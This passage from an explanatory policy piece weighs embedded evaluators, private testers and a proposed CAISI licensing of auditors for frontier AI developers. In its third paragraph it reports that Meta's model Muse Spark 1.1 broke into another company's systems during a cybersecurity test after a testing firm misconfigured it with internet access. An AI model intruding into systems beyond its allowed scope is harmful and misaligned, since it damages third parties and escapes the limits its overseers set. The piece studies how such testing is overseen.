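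Embedded evaluators would help most with capacity. The companies or a charity could fund them without waiting for Congress, and firms can usually pay more than NIST. But good testers are scarce, and some of those the companies attract would come from CAISI.

The evaluators would do less for independence. Unless a law requires otherwise, Larkfield decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement, and the contract determines what the evaluators may publish. They also couldn't use classified questions without clearance, and three evaluators at Larkfield would learn nothing about its rivals. Amodei's outline would make such evaluators compulsory, which would at least stop Larkfield from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

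Private testers also make mistakes and need oversight. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. An outside firm, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly and accidentally given the model internet access. The draft Great American AI Act would assign oversight of testers to CAISI, which would license independent organisations to audit developers. Each frontier company would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice.

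Supervising auditing firms could suit a small agency, because overseeing five or six of them takes fewer people than testing 33 models a year. But CAISI would still need enough testers to repeat some of the auditors' work, or it would have to accept their results unchecked. Developers might also be less open with CAISI once it had power over their auditors.
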